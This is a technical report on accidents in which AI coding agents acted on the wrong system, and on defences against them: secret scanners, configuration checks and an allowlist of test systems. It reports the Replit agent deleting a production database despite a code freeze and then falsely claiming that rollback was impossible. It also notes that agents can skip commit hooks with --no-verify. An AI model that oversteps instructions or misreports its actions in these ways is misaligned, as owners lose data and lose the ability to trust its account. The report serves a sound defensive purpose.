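The best evidence on newer models comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026), which presents 108 offline replications of 96 reported agent incidents. Each replication puts an agent in the situation described in the incident report. Nearly all have a control, which is usually identical except that it lacks the cause blamed in the report. Comparing the two shows how much of the harm comes from that cause, which the three benchmarks can't show for a live system.

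Five models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the luna and sol versions of GPT-5.6) each ran three times in every situation. Ten of the replications involve a wrong target, which here includes a wrong file path, payment recipient or unit as well as a wrong database. The models caused harm in 17–21% of these sessions and in 0% of the controls.

The risk of harm varied widely between replications, so a rate of about 20% does not mean that each session has a one-in-five chance of going wrong. All five models caused harm in 18 of the 108 replications, and none did in 51. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. In one replication, where a cleanup script reached the user's home directory, GPT-5.6-luna caused the damage in all 30 repeat sessions. In another, where an agent deleted and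 recreated an environment, the same model never caused the damage. Running a task ten times without an accident is therefore good evidence about that task but weak evidence about other tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of sessions across 63 replications of all kinds, compared with 15% to 35% for the five other models on the same 63. They report no separate wrong-target figure for Sonnet 5.5, and the comparison leaves out 30 replications in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison that also covered data loss and unauthorised transactions, but gave no rate for either model.

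Commercial harnesses did well on the same material. Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 each ran through ten replications of destructive accidents, unattended and without approval prompts. Each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all from the same replication, in which the agent reorganises documents that Apple's iCloud has moved online, leaving only empty placeholders on the disk. The agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. Neither product caused harm in its 27 sessions on the other nine replications, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

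Because the controls showed almost no harm, the accident rate in daily work is roughly the share of sessions that contain such a hazard, multiplied by the chance that the agent then acts on the wrong system. These experiments estimate the second number, but nobody has measured the first. Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 sessions a day and act on the wrong system in one of every five sessions that contain a hazard. The company would have an accident about every five days if one session in 1,000 contained a hazard, and about every 500 days if one in 100,000 did. The estimate depends less on the quality of the model than on how often a test suite or script points at a real system.

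### The Replit deletion

The best-known accident of this type happened in July 2025. The founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, an online development platform. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted the production database. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback function restored the data. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

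The agent may have understood that its commands would change live data, in which case it broke an explicit instruction. But development work and the live site shared one database, so it may have meant to work on a test copy. The public reports don't show which happened, and the agent's own account is unreliable, given what it said about the rollback.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the second version. In their replica, the agent's task is to repair a search function. According to the README, the preview, test and production systems share a database. Running the tests wipes 1,206 production records. In about half of the sessions, the agent ran the tests and wiped the records. No records were lost in the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database.

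The models behind this average again differed widely. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the records, including in 60 repeat sessions. GPT-5.6-sol deleted them in none of its three sessions and Sonnet 4.6 in one of three, so most of the harm must have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In Codex and Claude Code, both tested models stopped and asked for permission because of the freeze. The same accident looks less likely with those products today, at least when the README describes the shared database as plainly as it does here.

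### The Kiro outage

The second well-known case is disputed. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, went down in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and re-create the environment", according to the summary in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

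Amazon rejects this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same thing. It describes the event as extremely limited and says it received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and said elsewhere that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, as The Decoder reports. In TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

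The two accounts are partly compatible, because Amazon's explains why the deletion was possible and the newspaper's explains why it was attempted. Amazon's public statement does not describe the commands or who chose them, so outsiders can't tell whether Kiro misjudged the situation or an engineer approved a bad plan. It is also unclear whether the agent acted on the wrong system. It may have been working on the environment it was supposed to repair and chosen a far too drastic method.

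When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the case, no model deleted the environment. They point out that reports of such incidents give the harmful command but little of the session before it, so anyone replicating one has to guess the context. Their failure to reproduce the outage therefore does not support Amazon's version over the newspaper's.

### What incident reports leave out

Calculating a rate requires counts of both accidents and sessions, and public reports supply neither. Wang and colleagues collected 253 reported incidents from January 2025 to October 2026, of which 199 met their criteria. A wrong target was the cause in 25 of these, and in 23 of the 72 incidents that did real harm outside tests and demonstrations. In one, an agent relied on an outdated state file and deleted the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider. Wrong targets therefore account for about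 a third of published incidents with real-world harm, but this share doesn't measure how often agents make the mistake.

Most accidents probably never become public, especially if the company restored the data within an hour. The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026, in which an agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file, became known because a customer of the hosting provider wrote about it. If one wrong-target accident in 100 is publicly reported, the 23 reports represent 2,300 accidents. That would be one accident in about 4,300 agent sessions if there were ten million sessions, or one in about 435,000 if there were a billion. Both the reporting share and the number of sessions are guesses, and halving either would double the estimated rate.

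The trend in reports is no more informative. The catalogue has 63 qualifying incidents for all of 2025 and 136 for the first ten months of 2026. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Agents may have become more dangerous, but far more people were also using them, for longer tasks and with fewer approval prompts, and journalists had started looking for such stories. Comparing vendors has the same problem. Anthropic's products appear in 53 incidents and OpenAI's in 50, more than any other vendor's, probably because many people use them and the two companies publish a lot about their own tests.

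Even the published reports need checking. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 reports, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name, and found two that contradicted their own sources. One headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a Swedish television programme's finished season, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The attribution can also change inside a company. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an internal Amazon document about a later series of outages. The document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but somebody removed the reference before the meeting on the outages, according to CNBC. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

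Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. It is one of the few organisations that could check, because it knows how many changes its engineers make with and without agents and which ones caused an outage. A smaller company can do the same if its agents use their own accounts, because the audit log of a database or cloud service then records every production change an agent made. The company can divide the number of changes nobody asked for by the number of agent sessions to get a rate for its own systems, including accidents too small for anyone to report.

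## Finding exposed secrets and learning which still work

A secret scanner searches text for credentials and raises an alarm for each match. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real secrets that raise an alarm. Looser rules usually find more secrets but also cause more false alarms. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* that developers stop using a scanner that raises too many false alarms.

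### Known key formats

Many services give their keys a recognisable format. An AWS access key ID, for example, is `AKIA` followed by 16 capital letters or digits, which a scanner can find with the pattern `AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}`. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (*How Bad Can It Git?*, 2019) wrote patterns for 15 types of API key and 4 types of private key and searched public GitHub with them for almost six months. About 99% of the distinct strings they found passed further checks designed to filter out placeholders such as `AKIAXXXEXAMPLEKEYXXX`. After reviewing 240 strings by hand, they estimated that 89% of the secrets were sensitive. The rest were mostly genuine keys that protect nothing, such as those in a program's own tests.

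Strict patterns rarely raise false alarms, but they miss every secret without a fixed shape. Meli and colleagues left out passwords for this reason. A pattern can also miss keys of the right shape because of the text around them. Mishra (2026) found in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* that the open-source scanner Gitleaks 8.21.2 detects an AWS key in `cfg = "AKIA..."` but not in `f(AKIA...)`. The rule accepts only certain characters after the key, and these don't include a closing parenthesis, a comma or an ampersand, so Gitleaks also misses a key in the middle of a web address. The rules for six of the nine key types that it detected in the test had this flaw.

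### Entropy

To find secrets without a known format, scanners look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the string made up of its i-th distinct character, and the result is in bits per character. The invented key `q7Zt2mXv9KpL4wRb` has 16 different characters, each with a share of 1/16, so it scores 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4 bits. The word `practice`, the password of the shop's test database, has eight letters, and only the *c* repeats. Six letters contribute 1/8 × 3 bits each and the *c* contributes 1/4 × 2 bits, so the word scores 2.75 bits.

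*SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a scanner with a default threshold of 3.5 bits, which separates these two strings but misses the shop's live password, `w8Rk2vQx`. The password's eight different characters score exactly 3 bits, and no string of fewer than 12 characters can reach 3.5, however random it is. Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch the password, but it would also flag the word `customer`, which has eight different letters and so the same score.

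Longer strings cause false alarms instead. In an example from Basak and colleagues, `ThisIsAReallyLongString` scores 4.09 and a random 47-character string scores 4.12. (The paper prints the two scores in the wrong order.) Git's 40-character commit identifiers typically score about 3.7, and scanners often mistake them for secrets.

### Context rules and learned classifiers

A scanner can also use the surrounding text. A key for the sports app Strava is 40 lower-case letters and digits, a pattern that matches many harmless strings, so one rule also requires the word "strava" within 40 characters. This removes most of the false alarms but misses the key if the developer named the variable something else. Some false alarms remain. TruffleHog, another open-source scanner, reported `add-a-file-using-the-` as a GitLab token because it appeared in a web address containing "gitlab". Some tools skip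 whole file types to avoid false alarms. GitGuardian's scanner ggshield ignored HTML files, although HTML was among the five file types with the most secrets in Basak and colleagues' data.

A learned classifier replaces handwritten context rules with a model trained on labelled examples. Patterns collect candidate strings, and the model then labels each one as secret or harmless, usually from the string and about 200 characters around it. It can learn, for example, that a value next to the words "replace with your own key" is a placeholder. The classifier improves precision by rejecting harmless candidates, but each real secret it rejects lowers recall. It also can't find secrets that the patterns missed.

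### Live checks

The most direct test is to use the candidate in a harmless request to the service that issued it, such as asking for the account's name. If the service accepts the key, it is real and still works. A refusal is less conclusive, because the scanner may have only part of the credential. An AWS key ID, for example, works only with a second string, the secret access key. In Mishra's tests, TruffleHog, which is designed around such checks, reported none of the AWS key IDs that appeared alone and all of those that appeared with their secret access keys.

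A team that acts only on confirmed keys has almost no false alarms, but it ignores every secret the scanner can't check. GitGuardian (2026) estimates that about 46% of critical secrets have no validity check from the vendor. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in this estimate, because it sells a risk score as an alternative to relying on live checks. But a company's own databases do have this problem, since an outside scanner usually has no network route to them. A team should replace confirmed keys first but still review the unconfirmed ones.

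A successful check is also a poor measure of the possible damage, because the key may open only a test account. *AssetHarvester* (2024) addresses this by pairing each secret with the system it protects.

### Scores of the scanners

The main public benchmark is SecretBench, a set of 97,479 candidate strings found in 818 GitHub repositories using 761 patterns. Hand labelling identified 15,084 of them as real secrets. Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on these repositories. In the table, recall is the share of the 4,457 different secrets that a tool found at least once.

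| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's secret scanner | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| Commercial X (name withheld) | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 5% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 2% | 17% |
| Whispers | 0.6% | 38% |
| SpectralOps | 0.3% | 67% |

The comparison probably favours Gitleaks. According to *AssetHarvester*, SecretBench was built using Gitleaks and TruffleHog, so it is likely to lack secrets that both tools miss. *AssetHarvester* found 86 such secrets. If a scanner had reported one of them, the benchmark would have counted it as a false alarm.

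Each tool also did much better on some types of secret than on others. TruffleHog found 65 of the 66 database and server addresses containing credentials, while Gitleaks found only 27. Gitleaks found 51 of the 60 passwords, and TruffleHog only 10. A project like the invented shop, whose connection string contains its password, would do best to run both.

These scores are from 2023 and the tools have changed. Newer tests include Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Argus*, and Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *IssueGuard*, as well as Mishra's. All three tested Gitleaks, with very different results:

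| Test | Gitleaks version | Material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues | 8.2.7 | SecretBench repositories | 46% | 88% |
| *Argus* | 8.21.4 | 97 strings flagged by TruffleHog | 79% | 46% |
| *IssueGuard* | 8.18 | Reports of software problems | 49% | 90% |
| Mishra | 8.21.2 | 400 generated keys, 700 harmless strings | 100% | 80–90% |

The differences are too large and irregular to come from the version alone. They depend mostly on the test material, so none of these scores predicts how a scanner will do on a particular company's code. TruffleHog's detection rate also varied with the test material in Mishra's data, from 67% when each key was alone in a file to 83% when the keys appeared in a realistic settings file. Mishra's 400 keys belong to only ten types, and each tool found either all or none of the keys of a type. With so few types, the differences in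 recall between the tools were not statistically significant.

The share of false alarms varies just as much. Wang, Li and colleagues checked 2,000 of TruffleHog's alarms from a scan of public repositories and found that fewer than 3.4% were real leaks. Many of the false alarms came from two rules that flagged commit identifiers and default settings as GitHub and GitLab tokens. On three well-maintained Python projects, Mishra got only 12 alarms from Gitleaks and 27 from TruffleHog. A team can get a more useful estimate by running a scanner on its own repositories and checking 100 alarms by hand.

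### Language models as classifiers

*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on SecretBench candidates. GPT-4o reached 82% precision and 86% recall without examples, and 93% and 95% with several examples in the prompt. A small open model, LLaMA-3.1 8B, did better after training on the task, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.985. A company can run such a model on its own machines instead of sending possible secrets to an outside provider.

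Half of the strings in GPT-4o's SecretBench test were secrets, a far higher share than a scanner would normally encounter. *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024) used a more natural mix of candidate strings from issue reports, the messages in which users and developers describe problems with a program. About 11% of these candidates were secrets. GPT-4o, given examples, still had a recall of 93%, but its precision was only 70%. With its SecretBench error rates, its precision on such a mix would be about 63%, so the strings from issue reports were no harder to classify.

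*Argus* uses several GPT-4o agents to check a possible secret in three stages. They examine the string, then the text around it, and then which other files in the project refer to it. The last stage helps with private keys, which look the same whether they protect a payment system or belong to a test. Accuracy was 77% with the first two stages and 95% with all three. The full system had 96% precision and 95% recall, but the evaluation had only 97 cases, so the true precision could be anywhere from about 88% to 99%.

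IssueGuard is a browser extension that checks an issue report for secrets while the user writes it, before anything becomes public. It collects candidates with the usual 761 patterns, then uses CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code and text, to classify them and highlight the likely secrets. This takes about 0.2 seconds. On the issue-report benchmark, IssueGuard had 92.5% precision and 92.9% recall, better than GPT-4o. In a trial with 50 participants, 66% submitted secrets they had overlooked when checking by hand, even though they had been instructed to look for them. IssueGuard flagged these secrets in the assisted part of the trial.

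The recall figure covers only secrets the patterns had already collected, so IssueGuard must find a smaller share of all secrets in issue reports. The language models in these comparisons are also old. Gorijala scored a newer one, Claude Opus 4.7, alongside nine scanners, but the test was not independent because the same model had helped decide which strings in the benchmark were real secrets. A 2026 model would probably beat GPT-4o's scores but cost more per string than CodeBERT.

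### Ten thousand candidates

Precision depends on how common secrets are among the strings a scanner examines. IssueGuard's benchmark contained 888 secrets and 7,235 harmless strings. Its published scores imply that it found 825 of the secrets and raised 67 false alarms, so it wrongly flagged about 0.93% of the harmless strings. The same error rates applied to 10,000 candidates give:

| Secrets among the 10,000 | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
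|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,093 (the benchmark's share) | 1,015 | 78 | 82 | 92.5% |
| 100 | 93 | 7 | 92 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 93 | 9% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows. But if only ten of the strings are secrets, a reviewer has to read about 100 alarms to find nine of them.

The model's precision also dropped, to 51%, when the researchers tried it on 178 real repositories. Its recall was 87%. The published averages imply that only about 2% of the candidates there were secrets and that the model wrongly flagged 1.8% of the harmless ones, twice the benchmark rate. With the benchmark's error rates, precision would still have dropped to about 68%, so the smaller share of secrets explains more than half of the drop.

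### Secrets outside the repository

A coding agent handles many secrets that never enter a repository. A repository scan doesn't cover the agent's session records, which hold command output, or the configuration files for tool connections in the user's home directory. It covers a shared `.mcp.json` file only if somebody commits it.

Agents can also receive credentials in plain language. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* notes that detectors built for program code don't cover credentials in a skill's written instructions. Suppose a skill tells the agent to sign in with the shop's name followed by the year it opened. The password doesn't appear in the file, so no pattern or entropy threshold can find it. A language model could recognise that the sentence describes a password.

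Passwords and other secrets without a fixed format are hard to detect even when they appear in full. GitGuardian needed generic detectors, which rely on entropy and context, to find about 45% of the secrets it detected in 2025. Such secrets were connected to 35% of the incidents that its own risk score rated critical. A team that scans only for known key formats would miss them.

Secrets can also be exposed when an agent builds a website. Build tools can copy a secret into the code that visitors' browsers download, so it may be public even though the source code contains only a variable name. SecretSifter scans web traffic for such secrets. It found 79.8% of 198 values from 56 real applications, and 86.8% of its reports were correct. This was the best balance of recall and precision among the ten systems that Gorijala, its developer, compared. Forty of the values were identifiers that are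 useful only together with a secret. All 198 came from one security assignment, so the scores may not carry over to other sites.

Secrets also spread through the tools teams use to communicate. GitGuardian reports that 28% of the incidents it recorded at companies in 2025 arose entirely outside code, in services such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, and only 4% involved both code and these services. An agent with access to a company's chat can therefore read secrets that a repository scan would miss.

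### Where to put the scanner

| Scan | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before commit | The secret entering the project's history | Runs on the developer's machine and is easy to skip |
| At push | The secret reaching the shared or public repository | Usually limited to recognisable formats |
| In the build pipeline | The release of software that contains the secret | The secret is already in the repository |
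| On agent output | The secret reaching the model, a log or a message | Many harmless strings, so many false alarms |

A mistake is easiest to fix when a scan catches it before commit, because the developer only has to edit a file. But Git skips these scans if the commit command includes `--no-verify`, and an agent can add that option as easily as a person can. A team with unattended agents therefore also needs a check at push, on a server that the agent doesn't control. GitHub's Push Protection is one such check, but it covers new vendors only after a delay, and their keys can leak in large numbers. GitGuardian, for example, found 113,000 new DeepSeek keys on public GitHub in 2025.

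A pipeline scan runs too late to prevent exposure in a public repository. Meli and colleagues pushed test strings to GitHub once a minute for a day, and the strings appeared in its public search after a median of 20 seconds. The scan can still stop a release, and it can search more slowly and broadly because nobody is waiting for the result, but any secret it finds needs replacing.

Of the four methods, only scanning an agent's output can catch a secret the agent has read but not written into the code. To keep a secret from the model, the filter has to run before the harness sends the output to the model. A filter that only searches saved records finds the leak afterwards. *PRISM* (2026) looks for secrets while the models in a multi-agent system are generating text. That can stop an agent from repeating a secret, but the model has already received it by then.

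False alarms do more harm here than in a report that somebody reads later. If the filter blanks out a commit identifier because it looks random, the agent may be unable to finish its task. Searching for the exact values of the secrets on the machine avoids most of these false alarms. It would find `w8Rk2vQx`, which the entropy threshold missed, and leave commit identifiers alone. It misses secrets that the agent has encoded or that the team didn't know about, so the filter should also search for known key formats.

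### Revoking a leaked secret

Finding a secret doesn't stop anyone from using it. The owner has to revoke it so that the service no longer accepts it, and usually has to issue a replacement. Many owners never revoke theirs. Of the credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. If the decline continues at the same pace, more than half will still work in January 2028.

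The test covers only credentials that GitGuardian could check and that worked when it first found them, so this figure is not the share of all leaked secrets that still work. It also includes some low-impact secrets, a category in which GitGuardian places about 10% of working secrets. Even so, an attacker who searches old public code can expect to find many usable keys.

GitGuardian attributes the delay to the risk that replacing a credential will break whatever depends on it. The same password may be in several repositories, the build pipeline, container images (packaged copies of a program and its settings) and a supplier's system. If the owner revokes it before updating every copy, something stops working, and nobody may know in advance what. Leaving the secret alone causes no visible problem that day. The safer order is to issue the new secret, update every copy, watch for remaining uses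 of the old one and then revoke it. But if the secret is already public, this order gives attackers time to use it, so it is often better to revoke it first and accept a short outage.

Some owners don't respond to warnings about leaked secrets. In a joint study with Google, GitGuardian found leaked private keys for website certificates and sent over 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, but fewer than 10% responded. The certificates stopped being valid only after the researchers contacted the authorities that issued them. A company that issues keys can likewise revoke a leaked one if the customer does nothing.

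Many developers instead delete the line that contains the secret, but Git keeps earlier versions of the file, and anyone who can read the repository can open them. Meli and colleagues followed leaked secrets on GitHub for 16 days, and only 19% disappeared from the current files. None of the developers who removed a secret but kept the repository had rewritten the history to erase the old commit.

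Rewriting the history would not have been enough either, because it doesn't change copies that other people have already downloaded. Likewise, deleting an agent's session record from the laptop doesn't remove what the harness has already sent to the model's provider. After revoking a secret, the owner should try to sign in with it again. If the service still accepts it, the revocation failed or applied to a different key.

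## Checking whether a test configuration points at a real system

A secret scanner can recognise many keys by their format, but an address's format doesn't show whether tests should use it. In the invented shop, `db.shop.example:5432` is the correct database address in the production settings and a serious mistake in the test settings, although in both places the address is well formed, the server responds and the password works. The test setting is wrong only because the owner didn't intend tests to use that database, and the file doesn't record that intention. A reliable check therefore needs a list, written by the owner, of the systems that tests may use.

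Researchers call such a setting a legal misconfiguration, meaning that the software accepts the value but doesn't do what the owner wants. Most detection tools instead look for values that cause an error, which covers only some of the serious cases. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) cites a Facebook study in which 42% of the configuration errors behind high-impact incidents were obvious ones, such as typos.

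### Trying out settings at startup

Many programs read a setting only when they need it, so a mistake in the backup settings, for example, can stay hidden until somebody needs the backup. Xu and colleagues built a tool, PCheck, to find such mistakes when the program starts. It extracts the instructions in the source code that use each setting and runs them in a form that changes nothing. Instead of opening a log file, for instance, it checks that the file exists and that the program may write to it. If the trial run produces an error, PCheck reports the setting.

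PCheck caught 15 of 21 hidden errors that had caused real failures, and 29 of 37 new ones that the researchers had found in six widely used systems. The 15 of 21 is the fairer result, because the researchers drew on the 37 new errors when they designed the tool. On 830 configuration files from mailing lists and forums, PCheck found 282 errors and raised three false alarms. About two thirds of the 282 were values, such as an unreachable address, that failed on the machine running the check but were probably correct on their original machines.

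PCheck therefore takes the environment into account, but this doesn't help with a wrong target, because for a network address it tests only whether the machine can reach it. If the shop's test settings contain the production address and the route is open, the check passes even though the live database is exposed. If a firewall protects the database by blocking the route, the check reports an error.

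### Running existing tests with new settings

In *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (2020), Sun, Cheng and colleagues run a program's own tests with the configuration values about to go into production instead of the defaults. They converted the existing tests of five cloud systems into 7,974 such tests. These caught 62 of 64 real failures, 51 of them without manual changes to the tests. They missed 300 of 1,055 artificial errors (28%), mostly because no test exercised the effect of the wrong value or checked for it.

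The researchers also tested 92 configuration files from public Docker container images. Of the 537 values in these files, 85 failed, but 76 of those were correct inside their own image. These 76 failed only because the researchers' server lacked a certain file or address, or because the researchers were testing a newer version of the program.

A configuration test would catch a production address in test settings only if it checked which system it had reached. A test that saves an order and reads it back would pass on either the shop's test database or its production database. The method can also cause the accident, because it runs tests with production values. If the shop's tests empty the database before they start, running them with the production `DATABASE_URL` deletes the orders. Sun and colleagues say the tests should run in a hermetic environment, closed off from outside systems. The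 same precaution applies to *Ctest4J* (2024), a later framework that can run a Java project's tests with a production configuration.

### Scripts and language models

Teams often describe their servers and networks in scripts, which is called infrastructure as code. *AssetHarvester* summarises a 2019 study by Rahman and colleagues, who looked for seven kinds of security flaw in 5,232 such scripts from 293 open-source repositories. The most common flaw was a secret written into the script, with 1,326 cases. Such a search would flag a production password in a test script, but it would also flag a password for a practice system, so a match doesn't show which system is at risk.

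Language models can use names and descriptions that fixed rules ignore. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Ciri, a tool that gives a model the configuration file, a few examples of right and wrong settings, and relevant pieces of the program's code. Ciri asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most frequent answer. With Claude 3 Opus, it found 45 of 51 real misconfigurations in under a minute per file. The configuration tests found 41 of the same 51 without manual changes and all 51 with them, but took between 20 minutes and almost four hours.

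Ciri did worse on a larger set of artificial errors. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model with the best balance, found 79% of the wrong settings, but only 57% of its alarms were correct. The models tested were good at spotting malformed or out-of-range values but poor at finding settings that contradicted each other. A 2026 model would probably do better on both.

Lian and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that depend on the environment, and better models would not catch all of these. A model might flag a host named `prod.db.com` in a file named `.env.test`, but the address `10.0.3.17` doesn't show whether the machine behind it holds test data or customers' orders. Lian and colleagues suggest that a model could write a small script to run in the target environment, for example to find unreachable addresses. Such a script could also query a database for its name, but the name would still have to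 be checked against the owner's list.

| Method | Reported result | Would it catch a working production address in test settings? |
|---|---|---|
| PCheck | 44 of 58 hidden errors | No, it tests only whether the address is reachable |
| Configuration tests | 62 of 64 real failures | Only if a test checks which system it reached |
| Search for flaws in infrastructure scripts | 1,326 written-in secrets in 5,232 scripts | No, it flags the password whatever the password opens |
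| Ciri | 45 of 51 real misconfigurations | Only if a name gives the system away |

### Linking a password to its database

A target check has to identify which system a password opens, and the password itself is little help. *AssetHarvester* gives the example of a customer database on a public address whose password, `123456`, looks like a placeholder. In another of its examples, a much more complicated password protects a test database on the developer's own machine. Someone who saw only the two passwords would probably ignore the alert about the customer database.

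*AssetHarvester* uses three methods to find the address that belongs to each password. It searches for connection strings like the shop's, which contain both. It also follows values through Python code to the function that opens the connection, which works even if the password and the address are in different files. For the remaining passwords, it searches within three lines of the password for an address with a similar setting name, such as `mysql-host` near `mysql-password`. In a sample of 100 pairs, the password and the address were in the same string in 54 cases, elsewhere in the same file in 39, and in different files in 7.

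The researchers tested the tool on 1,791 pairs from 188 public repositories, for four types of database. It found 1,626 of them and reported 34 wrong pairs, for a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%. Searching nearby lines produced 25 of the wrong pairs, and following values through the code produced none. The tool found only 8 of the 25 pairs for Microsoft's SQL Server, because programs that use this database are often not written in Python.

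Its accuracy on a new project is probably lower. The benchmark leaves out another 323 database secrets because the researchers couldn't find the matching address by hand. With these included, the tool linked 77% of the secrets to a database. In a small survey about repositories outside the benchmark, developers confirmed 15 of 18 pairs and said the other three were wrong.

The link is useful because it gives a program an address to compare with the list of test systems. Checking whether `db.shop.example` is on that list is easier than judging whether `w8Rk2vQx` is a dangerous password. However, the tool reads files, not the environment in which a command runs. It could not have found the production address that the shop's reset script used, because that address existed only in a terminal variable.

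### How Claude Code deleted a live course platform

The target of a command can also depend on a file that few people think of as a setting. Terraform creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a written description, and it records the resources it manages in a state file. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource recorded in that file, so swapping the file changes what gets deleted, just as changing `DATABASE_URL` changes which database the shop's script resets.

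This happened to DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, on 26 February 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes it in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and adds to that account in an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He wanted to move a second website to AWS and added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. Sharing the setup would save him perhaps $5–10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he declined.

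Grigorev was working on a new laptop and believed the state file was stored online, but it was still on his old computer. Without the file, Terraform treated the platform as if it didn't exist. Its plan listed about a hundred resources to create, when Grigorev expected five or six. Claude Code was running without permission prompts, so it had already created some of them by the time he stopped it.

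Grigorev then asked the agent to delete only the new duplicates. He says he told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the resources. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the old one without Grigorev noticing. When the agent struggled to delete the remaining duplicates one by one, it proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler method, and he let it go ahead.

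The command would have deleted only duplicates if it had used the state file from a few minutes earlier. Because that file had been replaced, the command deleted the live database and its automatic backups, along with the servers and the network. AWS restored the database 24 hours later from a copy that customers can't see.

Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but `destroy` put the platform at risk only once the correct state file was back. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run Terraform commands and for mentioning the archive before checking that the cleanup was finished.

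Simple checks would have revealed the problem at four points:

| Point in the session | What was wrong | Check that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first plan | The state file was missing | Count the resources in the state: none, although the platform was running |
| After the first plan | About 100 new resources instead of 5 or 6 | Stop if a plan creates more than, say, ten resources |
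| After the agent unpacked the archive | A different state file was in place | Compare the file's lineage, a unique identifier that Terraform gives each new state, with the earlier one |
| Before `terraform destroy` | The command covered the live database | Run `terraform plan -destroy`, which only lists the deletions, and stop if a live resource is among them |

Checking the AWS account number would not have helped, because the old platform and the new site shared an account. Grigorev has since given the new site its own Terraform project, but he kept the single account because a second one seemed like too much work for one person. He also moved the state file to online storage and turned on deletion protection for the database in both Terraform and AWS. The AWS protection works no matter which state file is on the laptop. An agent with enough permissions can still turn it off, but only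 as a separate, explicit step.

Database tools have had the same problem. Prisma, which makes software for managing database structures, describes a case where a request to change one field ended with 87 tables being deleted. The `.env` file pointed at production, and nothing in Prisma's tool checked for that.

### A target check before the agent starts

None of the studies above tested a check against an owner's list, so there is no measured success rate for one. But the shop's reset and the Prisma case both began with a production address in the environment, which a simple comparison would have caught. The procedure has five steps:

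1. Write a list of the systems that tests may use, with an address and an identity for each. Keep the list where the agent can't edit it.
2. List every address and account that the test settings resolve to, in the same environment in which the agent will run.
3. Compare the addresses with the list. If one is missing from the list, refuse to start.
4. Ask each remaining service to identify itself, using a request that changes nothing.
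5. Start the agent only if every answer matches the list.

A list of allowed systems is safer than a list of forbidden ones. If somebody forgets to add a new test database to the allowed list, the agent doesn't start and the owner loses a few minutes. With a forbidden list, the check would let the agent run against any new production database that somebody forgot to add.

The second step has to use the values the program ends up with after combining its files, variables and defaults. Reading `.env` would have given the wrong answer in the shop. The step should cover sources such as environment variables, cloud profiles, the Terraform state, tool connections in `.mcp.json` with their fallback addresses, and addresses written into the code. A tool like *AssetHarvester* can help with the addresses in the code.

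For the shop's database, the first comparison takes only a few lines of Python at the top of the reset script:

```
import os, sys
from urllib.parse import urlsplit

ALLOWED = {("localhost", 5432)}
url = urlsplit(os.environ["DATABASE_URL"])
if (url.hostname, url.port) not in ALLOWED:
    sys.exit(f"{url.hostname}:{url.port} is not a test database")
```

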